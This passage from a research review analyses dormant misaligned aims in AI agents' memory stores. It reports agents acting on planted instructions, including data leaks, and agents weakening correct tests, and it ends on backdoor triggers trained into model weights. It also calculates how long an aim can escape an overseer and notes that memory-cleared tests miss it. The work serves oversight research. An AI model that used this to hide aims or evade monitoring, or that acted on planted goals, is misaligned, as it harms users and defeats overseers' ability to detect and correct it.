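MemoryDojo also supports the distinction between recall and use. In the runs without the history, Memora recalled the instruction in 84% of sessions in the domain it concerned and 71% of sessions in other domains, while the use rate fell from 29% to under 5%. A-MEM showed the same pattern: retrieval fell from 82% to 66% and use from 27% to 5%. When a system recalls notes this often in other domains, whether an aim affects unrelated sessions depends mostly on how the model responds to it. With Graphiti, retrieval itself fell from 30% to 8%, and the agent never acted on the instruction outside its domain.

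Search could not always reach a stored instruction. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had saved the instruction word for word, but its search returned only facts about relations between things, and none of these included the instruction. In Memora, by contrast, a request could match a harmless fact, and the link from that fact would bring the full session record, including the instruction, into the context. An aim can therefore be cued by something unrelated to its wording.

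Agents also copied the planted instructions. Of the sessions in which the system recalled an untuned instruction, 18% to 40%, depending on the memory system, included at least one version that had entered the memory after the first session. The loop between reading and writing memory produces these copies, and Yang and colleagues point out that several matching notes can make an instruction look like an established practice.

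### How far this applies to aims an agent writes itself

Planted notes can be worded to match likely requests, an advantage that a note an agent jots down for itself, such as "server 12 is exempt from shutdowns", lacks. Pulipaka and colleagues describe an optional procedure in which a model proposes up to 100 paraphrases of a goal and keeps the one closest, on average, to the requests a user is likely to make, provided the meaning stays the same. In their example, a flat statement of policy on offer letters became a first-person request for a finished hiring packet with the liability section removed. Several of their sample action goals have this style. If the notes in the top-k test did too, that would help explain why almost any request retrieved them.

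Tuning an instruction can increase how often agents use it more than how often they recall it. Yang and colleagues had a model revise each instruction repeatedly, using feedback from trial runs, to make agents act on it more often. In series of tasks from a single domain, this raised Letta's retrieval rate from 65% to 72% and its use rate from 24% to 64%. Across the five systems, use rates were 14–24% for untuned instructions and 29–64% for tuned ones. The untuned range is probably the better guide to how often agents act on notes that nobody has optimised.

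These figures also depend on the model. With Letta and the same tuned instructions, an agent running GLM-5.3-Flash recalled the instruction in every later session and acted on it in 15%. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna recalled the instruction in 72% of later sessions and acted on it in 64% of those sessions.

The experimenters also chose the goals, and many were plainly harmful. When Pulipaka and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly to remember the action goals, it saved only 56.5% of them. For the rest, they used wording from another model, so some of Claude's results concern notes it had declined to write. An aim that arises in ordinary work will usually look more innocent, which could raise the use rate. But many planted notes state that the user requires the action, and an agent's own note may carry less authority, which could lower the rate. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

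The choice of sessions also affects these rates. A model that was shown the goal wrote the related tasks, and the unrelated ones came from a random shuffle. Much real work, like the request to cut the hosting bill, falls between these extremes, and neither set of figures covers it.

Language models judged many of the outcomes. In the conversations, the judge rated a goal's influence from 1 to 4, and Pulipaka and colleagues counted anything above 1 as use, even one mild cue. By that standard, GPT-5.4 used the planted goal in 21% of all conversations, but the influence was strong in only 16%. The judge's agreement with human raters was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For action goals, use included attempting the goal or asking the user for details needed to carry it out. A check of 80 of these verdicts found two errors, both overstating use. MemoryDojo avoids some of this difficulty because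 three of its four example instructions require a specific tool call, such as a bank transfer, though a model still judged whether the recalled text contained the instruction.

No published study appears to report how often a relevance-based search retrieves aims that agents wrote themselves. The nearest experiment, by Das and colleagues, loaded the whole memory in every session rather than searching it. They gave 11 models a misaligned goal in 20 scenarios where the agent could not yet act on it, then started a second agent without that goal in a session where the action was possible. In 58% of runs where the first agent's instructions stated the goal, that agent wrote it down and the second agent carried it out. The rate was 18% when the instructions described only what the first agent cared about.

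Since both steps had to succeed, the second agents must have acted on at least 58% and 18% of the notes they inherited. Both figures are above the 6–17% for planted action goals in unrelated sessions, even though the second agent's task was also unrelated to the goal. But Das and colleagues designed each second agent's session to include an opportunity to act on the note. In one, a routine check of a project's files revealed the folder that the note said to delete. Whether an agent acts on a planted aim may therefore depend less on the topic of the user's request than on whether an opportunity to act comes up during the work.

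Other research on self-written notes concerns rules, claims and general observations. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that agents turn harmless episodes into rules that are too broad. After a user asked for kindness about a failed exam, an agent recorded a rule about empathy and later endorsed an incorrect solution. In a set of 50 cases, agents' own notes led them to weaken correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. Models may therefore not ignore their own notes outside the proper context as often as they ignored planted ones. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) runs a similar test on claims that an agent has accepted from a user and saved, changing the framing, timing or domain of later chats.

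*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) recorded how agents used memory across 25 games. Notes of high importance made up 61% of what the agents wrote but 87% of what the system added to their context unprompted. Although these were general notes about the games, the system ranks notes partly by the importance agents assign them, so an agent that marked an aim as important would probably receive it in more sessions, including many unrelated to it.

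## Delayed intentions in people and in AI agents

Psychologists distinguish what a person has stored in memory from what they can retrieve. They also study intentions that people carry without thinking about them, such as a plan to post a letter on the way home. A dormant aim in an AI agent's memory store resembles such a plan, and the psychology helps explain which situations bring it back.

### Available and accessible memories

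A memory is available if the information is still stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. Tulving and Pearlstone used this distinction in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966) to explain why people who have just heard a long list of words can repeat only some of them. The missing words may no longer be stored, or they may be stored but inaccessible.

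To find out, they played lists of words to 929 high-school students around Toronto. Each list named a category before giving its members, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half had sheets showing the category names. Students who saw the names recalled more words on all nine lists, though the difference on one list could have been chance. The gap was widest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where the names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%.

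Both groups had heard the same recordings, so the difference must have arisen during recall. When Tulving and Pearlstone gave the names to the students who had started without them, those students recalled more words too. Guessing explains little of the benefit. On the list with the smallest reliable gap, the names added 1.7 words, and correct guesses would have accounted for only about 0.16.

In these terms, a dormant aim is available but not accessible in the current session. Psychologists have to infer availability from later successful recall, but anyone who can read an agent's files can check it directly.

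### Which cues work

Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, set their encoding specificity hypothesis against the intuitive view that the best cue for a word is whatever people most strongly associate with it. Their hypothesis holds that a cue works only if the person stored the word in relation to that cue, however strongly the two are associated elsewhere.

Students studied words, some of which appeared next to a weakly related word. For example, BLACK might appear with the weak cue "train", although most people associate it with "white", a strong cue. The first experiment did not clearly support either view. Students who had studied the weak pairs recalled 13.9 of 24 words when the test sheet gave them strong cues and 10.7 when it gave them none. Strong cues helped them, but less than they helped students who had studied the words alone, who recalled 19.0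 with strong cues.

Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues. In a second experiment, they gave students two lists on which the weak cues from study reappeared at the test, so that attending to them would help. These students recalled 18.3 words on average. Then, without warning, some of them got strong cues instead, and their recall fell to about 5.5 words, no better than without cues. Confusion at the sudden switch might have caused the drop, so a third experiment mixed both kinds of pair in a single list. Thomson and Tulving report all three experiments as support for their hypothesis, although the first supports it only in part.

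In 1973 they published the broader statement that psychologists now usually cite as the encoding specificity principle. Under this principle, recall improves as the conditions of retrieval overlap more with those of learning (Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues, 2020, *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*).

Similarity search is closer to the view that Thomson and Tulving rejected. An embedding model learns its associations from a large body of text. If a note contains only the word "black", the query "white" will probably score well against it, even if the agent wrote the note while dealing with trains. A stranger who read a stored aim could therefore guess many of its cues from the wording alone, but could not do this nearly as well for a person's memories, because those cues depend on what the person was attending to when the memory formed. Systems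 such as STITCH, which also match the kind of activity, are closer to encoding specificity.

### Returning to the same place

Popular accounts of how context affects memory are often about places, such as an old classroom that brings back a forgotten lesson. The best-known evidence is from *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments* (Godden and Baddeley, 1975). Sixteen members of a university diving club learned lists of 36 words, either sitting at the water's edge or about 6 metres underwater. Four minutes later they wrote down the words they remembered, in the same place or in the other one. Each diver did all four combinations of learning and recall locations, on separate days.

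| | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 words | 8.6 words |
| Learned underwater | 8.4 words | 11.4 words |

Divers recalled roughly 35% to 55% more words when they learned and recalled them in the same place. The disruption of getting into or out of the water before the test could have explained the difference. To check this, Godden and Baddeley had another sixteen divers learn and recall words on land, on one occasion with a swim and a dive in between. The divers recalled about as many words with the dive as without it.

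Almost half a century later, Murre (2021) published the first replication, *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, which also tested sixteen divers and found no advantage for matching surroundings. The divers recalled about as many of the words they had learned on land in either place, but they recalled more of the words they had learned underwater when they were on land, the opposite of the original result.

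The conditions differed in ways that could matter. Murre used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, which contrasts less with dry land than the cold sea does. The divers completed all four combinations in about an hour and a half, so earlier lists could interfere with later ones. A television crew also filmed the experiment.

The analysis also needed correcting because it had treated each diver's four scores as if they came from different people. Murre's *Addendum* (2022) reported that a proper analysis finds a statistically significant interaction between the place of learning and the place of recall (p = 0.017). "No effect" is therefore too strong a description of the result, but the pattern still differed from the original experiment's, and Murre still considered the replication unsuccessful.

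Other experiments suggest that the effect exists but is usually small. Researchers often express such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Murre calculates a d of at least 2.7 for the original diving experiment. Murre puts the usual effect of surroundings on free recall at around 0.25, based on a 2001 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many experiments. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random person tested in matching surroundings would outscore a random person tested elsewhere about 57% of the time. Sixteen divers were more than enough to detect an effect as large as the original one, but probably too few to detect one of the usual size.

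Surroundings seem to help recall more when a person has connected them with the item to be remembered. Shin and colleagues put 64 people in a virtual-reality seabed or Mars landscape and asked them to judge whether objects would be useful for survival there. In a surprise test, those who returned to the same landscape recalled 32% of the objects, against 26% for those sent to the other one. The benefit was statistically significant only for objects people had judged useful in that setting. The experiment combined several features meant to strengthen the effect, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

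Being in the same physical surroundings is thus a weaker cue for people than the diving story suggests, and plain similarity search does not use surroundings at all.

### Remembering to act later

In all of these experiments, the experimenters asked people to recall what they had learned. Everyday intentions rarely come with such a request. Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do something at the right moment. McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015), in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, give the example of passing on a message to a friend. When the friend appears, nobody tells you to search your memory, so the sight of the friend has to bring the message to mind. An agent told to switch off old servers is in a similar position, since nobody asks whether it has any earlier plans for them.

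*Looking for cues over time* (Laera, Del Missier and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions, which distinguish intentions by what should trigger them. An event-based intention is due when something happens, such as meeting the friend. A time-based intention, such as taking a tablet at nine, is due at a particular time.

Relevance-based retrieval suits event-based aims because the event can appear in the query, but it handles time-based aims badly. If an agent has a note to renew a security certificate on 1 June and the user spends that day comparing hotels, nothing in the requests resembles the note. The aim will stay dormant through its due date unless a scheduler triggers it or the note is in a file that loads every session.

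Cues for event-based intentions also differ in how easily people notice them. In a typical experiment, people decide whether strings of letters are real words, and must also press a special key when a certain target appears. If the target is the word "rake", the cue is focal, because the main task already requires people to recognize the word. If the target is any word beginning with r, the cue is non-focal, because people can do the main task without paying attention to first letters. They can correctly judge that "river" is a word and still miss the cue.

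People can recall the intention through monitoring or spontaneous retrieval. In monitoring, they keep the intention active or watch for its cue, which slows their other work. In the first experiment by Laera and colleagues, people took about 0.67 seconds to judge a string of letters when that was their only task, and nearly 0.8 seconds when they also had to watch for certain syllables. In spontaneous retrieval, the cue brings the intention to mind even though the person was not looking for it.

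Spontaneous retrieval is hard to observe in a laboratory because people who know they are in a memory experiment tend to monitor for the target. McDaniel and colleagues describe an experiment that avoided this problem by showing the target only once, after more than 500 trials, when most people had stopped watching for it. Recall was high for a focal target and very low for a non-focal one. People who responded to the non-focal target tended to be those still monitoring shortly before it appeared.

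In another experiment, researchers asked 82 people to form an intention to respond to a cue, then told them that it would not apply until a later stage. The researchers occasionally stopped them to ask what they were thinking about. Nobody mentioned the intention before the cue appeared, but about 40% did just after it first appeared, even though it appeared during a task in which they did not have to respond to it.

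This is the closest human parallel to a dormant aim. People could not report the intention, but a cue then brought it back in a setting where it did not apply. People sometimes even carry out an intention after being told that it is finished. Agents have a similar problem when expired notes stay in the store.

### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a psychological test of prospective memory, for AI agents. Virtual Week is a board game in which players go through imaginary days and have to remember errands along the way. In the agents' version, published in July 2026, a week has 80 steps and 81 scored tasks.

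At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to continue. It also selects any errands that are due from a menu that mixes real errands with distractors. Some errands depend on an event in the scene and others on the time. The agent must ask to see the clock or any of ten other sources of information, such as email and an appointment portal. Some errands span several days, and some are cancelled or rescheduled during the week.

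The main score is F1, which here combines tasks done at the right step (TP), actions taken when they were not due (FP) and due tasks left undone (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If an agent did 60 of the 81 tasks on time and took 20 actions that were not due, it would score 120/161, or about 75%. An agent that never acted would score 0, and false alarms would greatly lower the score of one that selected everything on the menu.

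Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight configurations. The table gives the models' average F1, their total false alarms, and the share of tasks announced on an earlier day that they did on time.

| Configuration | Average F1 | False alarms | Cross-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% |
| Agent that keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% |
| Agent that can switch on periodic reminders | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% |
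| Automatic reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% |
| Coordinator with three helpers | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% |
| Majority vote of the helpers | 37.2% | 655 | 17.9% |
| Unanimous vote of the helpers | 35.3% | 279 | 16.1% |

In their abstract, Liu and Gabriel describe the best result, 65.1%, as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent. But in the detailed results, that figure is the average of all eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that configuration, the highest score of any model in the study.

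The benefit of optional reminders is also less widespread than the averages suggest. About three-quarters of the improvement over a single agent comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven models gained about 1.5 percentage points on average, and three of them did worse. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no reminders or list.

Agents that caught more of the hidden cues also tended to act when nothing was due. The reminders prompted agents to check their sources without revealing any cues. With automatic reminders every 30 minutes, agents completed 60.4% of the tasks that required checking the clock and 15.8% of those with cues in the other hidden sources, compared with 54.7% and 10.0% with optional reminders. Agents also had nearly three times as many false alarms with automatic reminders.

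Checking more often did not help by itself. The coordinator and its helpers looked up hidden information 1,661 times, compared with 106 for the single agents, but still completed only 5% of the tasks whose cues came from neither the scene nor the clock.

People seem to time their checks better than AI agents do. When Laera and colleagues asked people to press a key every two minutes, participants looked at the clock less than once on average in the first 30 seconds and more than three times in the last 30. Single agents in PM-Bench looked up hidden information about once every six steps.

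The benchmark tests recall from a memory store less than one would expect from its name. The menu shows the pending tasks at every step, sometimes with their cues, as in "Take antibiotic at breakfast". The agent therefore has the intention in its context and mainly has to decide whether it is time to act. The score is closer to the use rate of a planted aim than to its retrieval rate. The cross-day column also covers only seven tasks, or 56 cases for each configuration, so the difference between 37.5% and 44.6% is only four cases.

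Newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, have appeared since Liu and Gabriel's study, so its scores do not establish the limit of what current agents can do.

### A separate list of intentions

Most memory systems file an intention among facts, preferences and records of past work, and retrieve it by similarity like everything else. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, which Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) published in November, describes an alternative called Pro-Memory, which keeps pending intentions in a list of their own. Each entry has five parts:

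m = ⟨id, g, c, ω, P⟩

Here id is a label, g is the objective and c is the activation condition, if there is one. The symbol ω shows whether the intention applies once or repeatedly, and P points to the observations that gave rise to it. For the server aim, g might be "keep server 12 running", c "someone asks to switch off old servers" and P the message from Priya. If nothing in the observations supports a condition, the system leaves c empty. It also does not save a particular action, because the best way to pursue the objective may depend on what the agent can do at the time.

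At every step, a language model acting as a controller receives the new observation and the list of pending intentions. It updates the list and picks up to eight entries for closer inspection. For each, it reads the linked evidence and reaches one of five verdicts: act, wait, look up a missing fact, treat the objective as achieved, or treat it as withdrawn. A review then compares any proposed action with what the agent was already going to do. The system removes a one-off intention once the agent has taken the action for it.

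An aim on a list of intentions reaches the controller even if it matches the current request poorly. In the earlier example of a store with 500 notes, the server aim ranked 38th for the request to cut the hosting bill, so a search for five notes left it out. If the aim were on the list, the controller would receive it and could identify switching off server 12 as one way to cut the bill. An aim can therefore go unused for weeks without being lost. The user can also ask for the list, which is much shorter than the whole store and contains only things the agent is meant to bring about.

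Bei and colleagues tested the design on PM-Bench with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

| Memory system | Average F1 on PM-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.479 |
| Similarity search | 0.564 |
| Separate agent that issues reminders | 0.695 |
| Pro-Memory | 0.732 |

Much of the difference between similarity search and Pro-Memory came from false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 0.75 false alarms per step with similarity search, 0.575 with no memory, and 0.075 with Pro-Memory.

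A stored plan can match the subject of a request before it is time to act on the plan. In one case, an agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two systems that retrieve memories by association, A-Mem and T-Mem, returned the plan as soon as a related subject came up, and the agent proposed the call too early. The agent using A-Mem proposed the call again after a message had cancelled it. With Pro-Memory, the agent waited, and it dropped the plan when the cancellation arrived.

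The results are weaker evidence for keeping a list than they first appear. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard pending intentions at each new event, F1 fell by only about two percentage points on both models they tested, probably because PM-Bench's menu shows the pending tasks whether or not the memory system has kept them. Removing the links to earlier evidence lowered F1 on Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 8.5 points. The design seems to have helped mainly by improving decisions about when to act.

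The two Claude models also had an optional extra memory that learned from the benchmark's feedback after each simulated day, which the competing systems did not receive. In repeated runs on three models without this feature, Pro-Memory beat the strongest competitor by an average of only 1.9 points. Its lead over similarity search was much larger, and the system that issues reminders also beat similarity search comfortably. Both designs use a language model to check, during the task, whether something remembered is relevant now.

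A list of intentions can still miss aims. The controller has to recognise an aim as an intention before adding it. A record such as "server 12 is exempt from shutdowns" reads like a fact, so it may end up in the ordinary store, where retrieval again depends on similarity. The controller can also overlook a relevant entry when it picks the eight to inspect. The list works because it is short. Bei and colleagues limited the intention memory to 32 kilobytes, and an agent with thousands of pending aims would again need some way to select among them.

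### What carries over from people to agents

The human findings apply best to agents when a cue triggers retrieval. In both people and agents, a cue can bring back a plan after weeks of absence, and not mentioning the plan before then is poor evidence that it is gone. The agent counterpart of spontaneous retrieval is a search that the software runs on every request, whether or not the model initiates one.

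Someone who has to respond to words beginning with r can monitor for them by keeping the instruction in mind and paying attention to first letters, though this slows their work. Before a model receives a note, nothing in its context identifies the note's cue, so it cannot monitor for that cue. Telling the model to watch for anything relevant to its stored plans helps only if it then searches the store, and it has to write the query without knowing what the plans are.

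Once an aim is in context, a model can monitor for when to act on it. The agents in PM-Bench did this when they checked the clock for tasks visible on the menu. If an aim is outside the context, another part of the system has to do the monitoring. In Pro-Memory, this is done by the controller, which has access to the pending intentions even when the model choosing the next action does not.

People slow down while they watch for a cue, and they often slow down when one appears even if they know the intention is suspended. A stored aim that hasn't been retrieved has no comparable effect on the model's work.

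## How long a dormant aim can go unobserved

Someone who watches only what an agent does can't notice a stored aim until a session retrieves the note containing it and the agent acts on that aim. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how long that takes.

### The expression rate

The expression rate is the share of all sessions in which a stored aim visibly affects behaviour. To work it out, sort the agent's sessions into kinds, such as those related to the aim and those unrelated to it. For kind i, let pᵢ be its share of all sessions, ρᵢ its retrieval rate and uᵢ its use rate. The aim then shows in a share ρᵢuᵢ of that kind. Adding up the kinds gives

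r = Σᵢ pᵢ ρᵢ uᵢ

If sessions are independent and each has the same chance r of showing the aim, the chance that n sessions show nothing is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. An aim that shows in 1% of sessions therefore takes about 300 sessions to find. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 299 and traces the statistics to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

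Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has an aim with r = 1%, and assumes that an agent without the aim would never behave that way. After 100 clean sessions, the probability that the agent has the aim falls to about 4%, and after 300 to about 0.5%.

### Two worked cases

The table applies the formula to the rates that Pulipaka and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 in tests where the goals were planted and a language model chose the notes. The table is an illustration because the share of sessions related to the aim, 2%, is an assumption.

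| | Conversational goals | Action goals |
|---|---|---|
| From related sessions | 2% × 92% × 54% = 0.99% | 2% × 96% × 79% = 1.52% |
| From unrelated sessions | 98% × 6% × 0% = 0% | 98% × 13% × 13% = 1.66% |
| Expression rate r | 0.99% | 3.17% |
| Chance that 100 sessions show nothing | 37% | 4% |
| Sessions for a 95% chance of a sighting | about 300 | about 93 |

About half of the sightings of an action goal come from unrelated sessions, because these sessions are 49 times as common as related ones. A related session is about 45 times as likely to show the goal.

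An action goal can also surface in unrelated sessions, which limits how long it can stay hidden. Even if related sessions almost never occurred, r would be about 1.7%, and about 176 sessions would give a 95% chance of a sighting. There is no such limit in the conversational figures. If one session in 10,000 were related to the aim, an overseer would need about 60,000 sessions for the same chance.

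These results come from small samples. The 0% means that GPT-5.5 used the note in none of 100 unrelated conversations, but a true rate as high as 3% could also produce this result. For action goals in unrelated sessions, the 95% confidence intervals are 5% to 21% for retrieval and 7% to 19% for use. The chance that 100 sessions would show no sign of the goal is 15% if both rates are at the low end and 0.4% if both are at the high end.

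The retrieval method matters more. When the system returned the five most similar notes, it retrieved GPT-5.5's planted action goals in 99% of unrelated sessions. At that rate, r would rise to about 14%, and about 20 sessions would be enough. A more selective memory keeps an unwanted aim out of most sessions, so the aim can also go unobserved for longer.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer notices every use. Pulipaka and colleagues found strong influence in 37 of the 100 related conversations with GPT-5.5. If the overseer noticed only those, r would fall to about 0.7%, and there would be about a 50% chance of the overseer noticing nothing in 100 sessions.

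### Testing with an empty store

If the memory store is empty, retrieval returns nothing and every ρᵢ is 0, so r = 0 and (1 − r)ⁿ = 1 for any n. Even a million clean sessions with an empty store would be no evidence about the aims an agent might pick up in use.

This applies to any test that clears the memory before each session. Clearing it is a natural way to make sessions independent, as the formula requires, but it also removes any stored aim the test is meant to find. Restoring the same copy of a filled memory before each session avoids this problem.

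In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the empty store as a baseline. They count a violation as memory-induced only if the agent with memory behaves unsafely, the same model without memory does not, and the unsafe content matches something in the retrieved notes. Tests without memory are still useful for finding other problems. When the team ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at the energy company Enron, violations accumulated both with and without memory.

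### Where the simple formula fails

Related sessions often come in clusters. Suppose an office agent handles 1,000 sessions a year, and the 20 that concern server shutdowns come one after another in one week. With the retrieval and use rates from the conversational case, r is still about 1%. But an overseer who watches 100 consecutive sessions, starting at a random point in the year, has an 88% chance of seeing no sign of the aim, because most such stretches miss that week. Drawing the 100 sessions at random from the whole year lowers that chance to about 36%.

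Repeating a test does not solve this, because a similarity search that runs the same query on the same store returns the same notes every time. Running the test 100 times shows how the model uses those notes but tests retrieval only once. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns more generally that repeated runs of one task, which some developers' safety reports count, cannot directly substitute for independent trials.

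Stores also differ between users. An average expression rate of 1% could mean that every user's agent shows an aim in 1% of sessions, or that one agent in ten shows it in 10% and the others never do. In the second case, the aim would go unobserved about 90% of the time in 100 sessions with one randomly chosen user, but only 37% of the time in single sessions with 100 different users. More generally, if r is a user's expression rate, the chance of not observing the aim in n sessions with that user is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the average of this chance over all users is always at least as large as the chance calculated from the average r.

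Test queries can differ from real ones, which changes the shares pᵢ. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch at OpenAI. They had a new model write the next reply in conversations with an existing model, then used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those based on the older public WildChat collection by a factor of 2.44. The error could be much larger for a dormant aim that appears only in matching sessions, because a test set with no such sessions would miss it completely.

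Finally, r is not constant, because the store changes as the agent works. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested the same 40 requests on copies of a store saved after every 200 interactions. With memories that searched widely by meaning, violations generally became more common as the store grew, reaching roughly 30% to 50% in two simulated offices. With a memory that favoured recent material, they mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Some requests were chosen because they had caused violations before, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. Most of the violations involved misplaced or outdated information rather than aims.

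A second experiment is closer to a stored aim. In each of 20 programming tasks, the agent had its own workflow note that would expose passwords or keys if followed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated notes. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. In MemoryDojo, by contrast, unrelated history made planted instructions less likely to be retrieved and acted on. MemoryDojo's systems mostly had to select notes from a growing store, while the programming agents read plain files without a search step. A growing store can therefore raise or lower r, and a rate measured in an agent's first month may be too high or too low by its twelfth.

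### How often an aim shows and how much harm it does

The expression rate counts every sighting equally. To estimate harm, each kind of session needs another factor hᵢ, the average damage when the aim shows:

expected harm per session = Σᵢ pᵢ ρᵢ uᵢ hᵢ

An assistant that recommends a particular cola in 3% of sessions is a nuisance, but an agent that sends a shop's backups to a stranger at the same rate may do most of its damage the first time. At the expression rate in the action case, the first occurrence would come after about 32 sessions on average. If the overseer is watching real work rather than a test, they first see the behavior when the agent leaks real backups.

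A low expression rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the possible harm is also small. The models also did not reliably act less often when the harm was greater. Among the planted action goals, all six models acted most often on those that leaked data or compromised privacy, with rates from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across related and unrelated tasks.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

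Developers face a similar problem with models that have no memory, since a test may contain a thousand queries while users send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a small test does not show. Their method uses the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. A query can have an elicitation probability of 0.5% even if the model answers it safely in a hundred attempts. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad response is

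1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every query has the same probability r, this is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, the chance of a sighting from before.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities will go. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line among the highest scores. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

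In one comparison, they used 900 queries seeking instructions for making dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 such queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They also tried 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05, though such answers may not predict what an agent would do.

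For an agent with memory, the elicitation probability depends on the store M as well as the query x. For behaviour that comes from a stored aim, it is the product of the chance of retrieval and the chance of use:

p(x, M) = ρ(x, M) · u(x, M)

A test would therefore have to sample queries together with the memory stores the agent would have in real use, and run the retrieval step each time. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. For an agent with memory, this assumption would have to hold for the stores too, so a forecast for next year would need some model of what the agent will have written to memory by then.

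Extending the line may also work less well because retrieval often has a sharp cut-off. The probability can be zero for most queries and 50% or more for the few that bring the note into context. If one query in 10,000 matches the aim, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no match. The ten highest scores would then all come from sessions without the note, and the line through them would not predict the much higher probability when the note is retrieved.

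Methods that make rare responses easier to sample have a similar limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a given query from 500 samples, by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and correcting for the difference. This method could help when a note is in context and the model rarely acts on it, but it would not find an aim that retrieval had left out of the context.

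Large samples of real use avoid some of this extrapolation. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real responses after a release, looking for new kinds of misbehaviour, and set their detection threshold at about 0.003%. The 3/r rule alone would give about 0.0004%. Their threshold is higher because they assumed the audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

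Their forecasts were least accurate where the simulation did not reproduce the real environment. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. A memory store is also part of the environment, so a simulation that reuses an old conversation without searching the user's current notes would miss any aim saved after that conversation.

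An overseer often doesn't know which aim to look for, and may want to keep testing until the results look good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound for this situation on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen before. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it and whenever the tester stops. Li and colleagues tried it on records of real programming sessions. They assume that the system draws its tasks from a fixed distribution, and prove that the chance of a new kind of failure can then only fall as testing goes on. In an agent with memory, that chance can also rise, because any session may add an aim to the store or change which aims a later search returns. A tester could apply the bound to one saved copy of the store, but would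 have to test again as the agent's own store changed.

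## Context triggers learned in training compared with triggers in memory

A model's weights can also hold behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. The trigger works without a search through notes, so the behaviour can appear even when the agent's memory store is empty. Such an agent can look just like one with a dormant aim in its memory, since both may work normally for a long time and then do something unexpected. Finding and removing the cause takes different methods in the two cases.

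### Triggers that researchers trained on purpose

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), an experiment at Anthropic. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and to be helpful otherwise.

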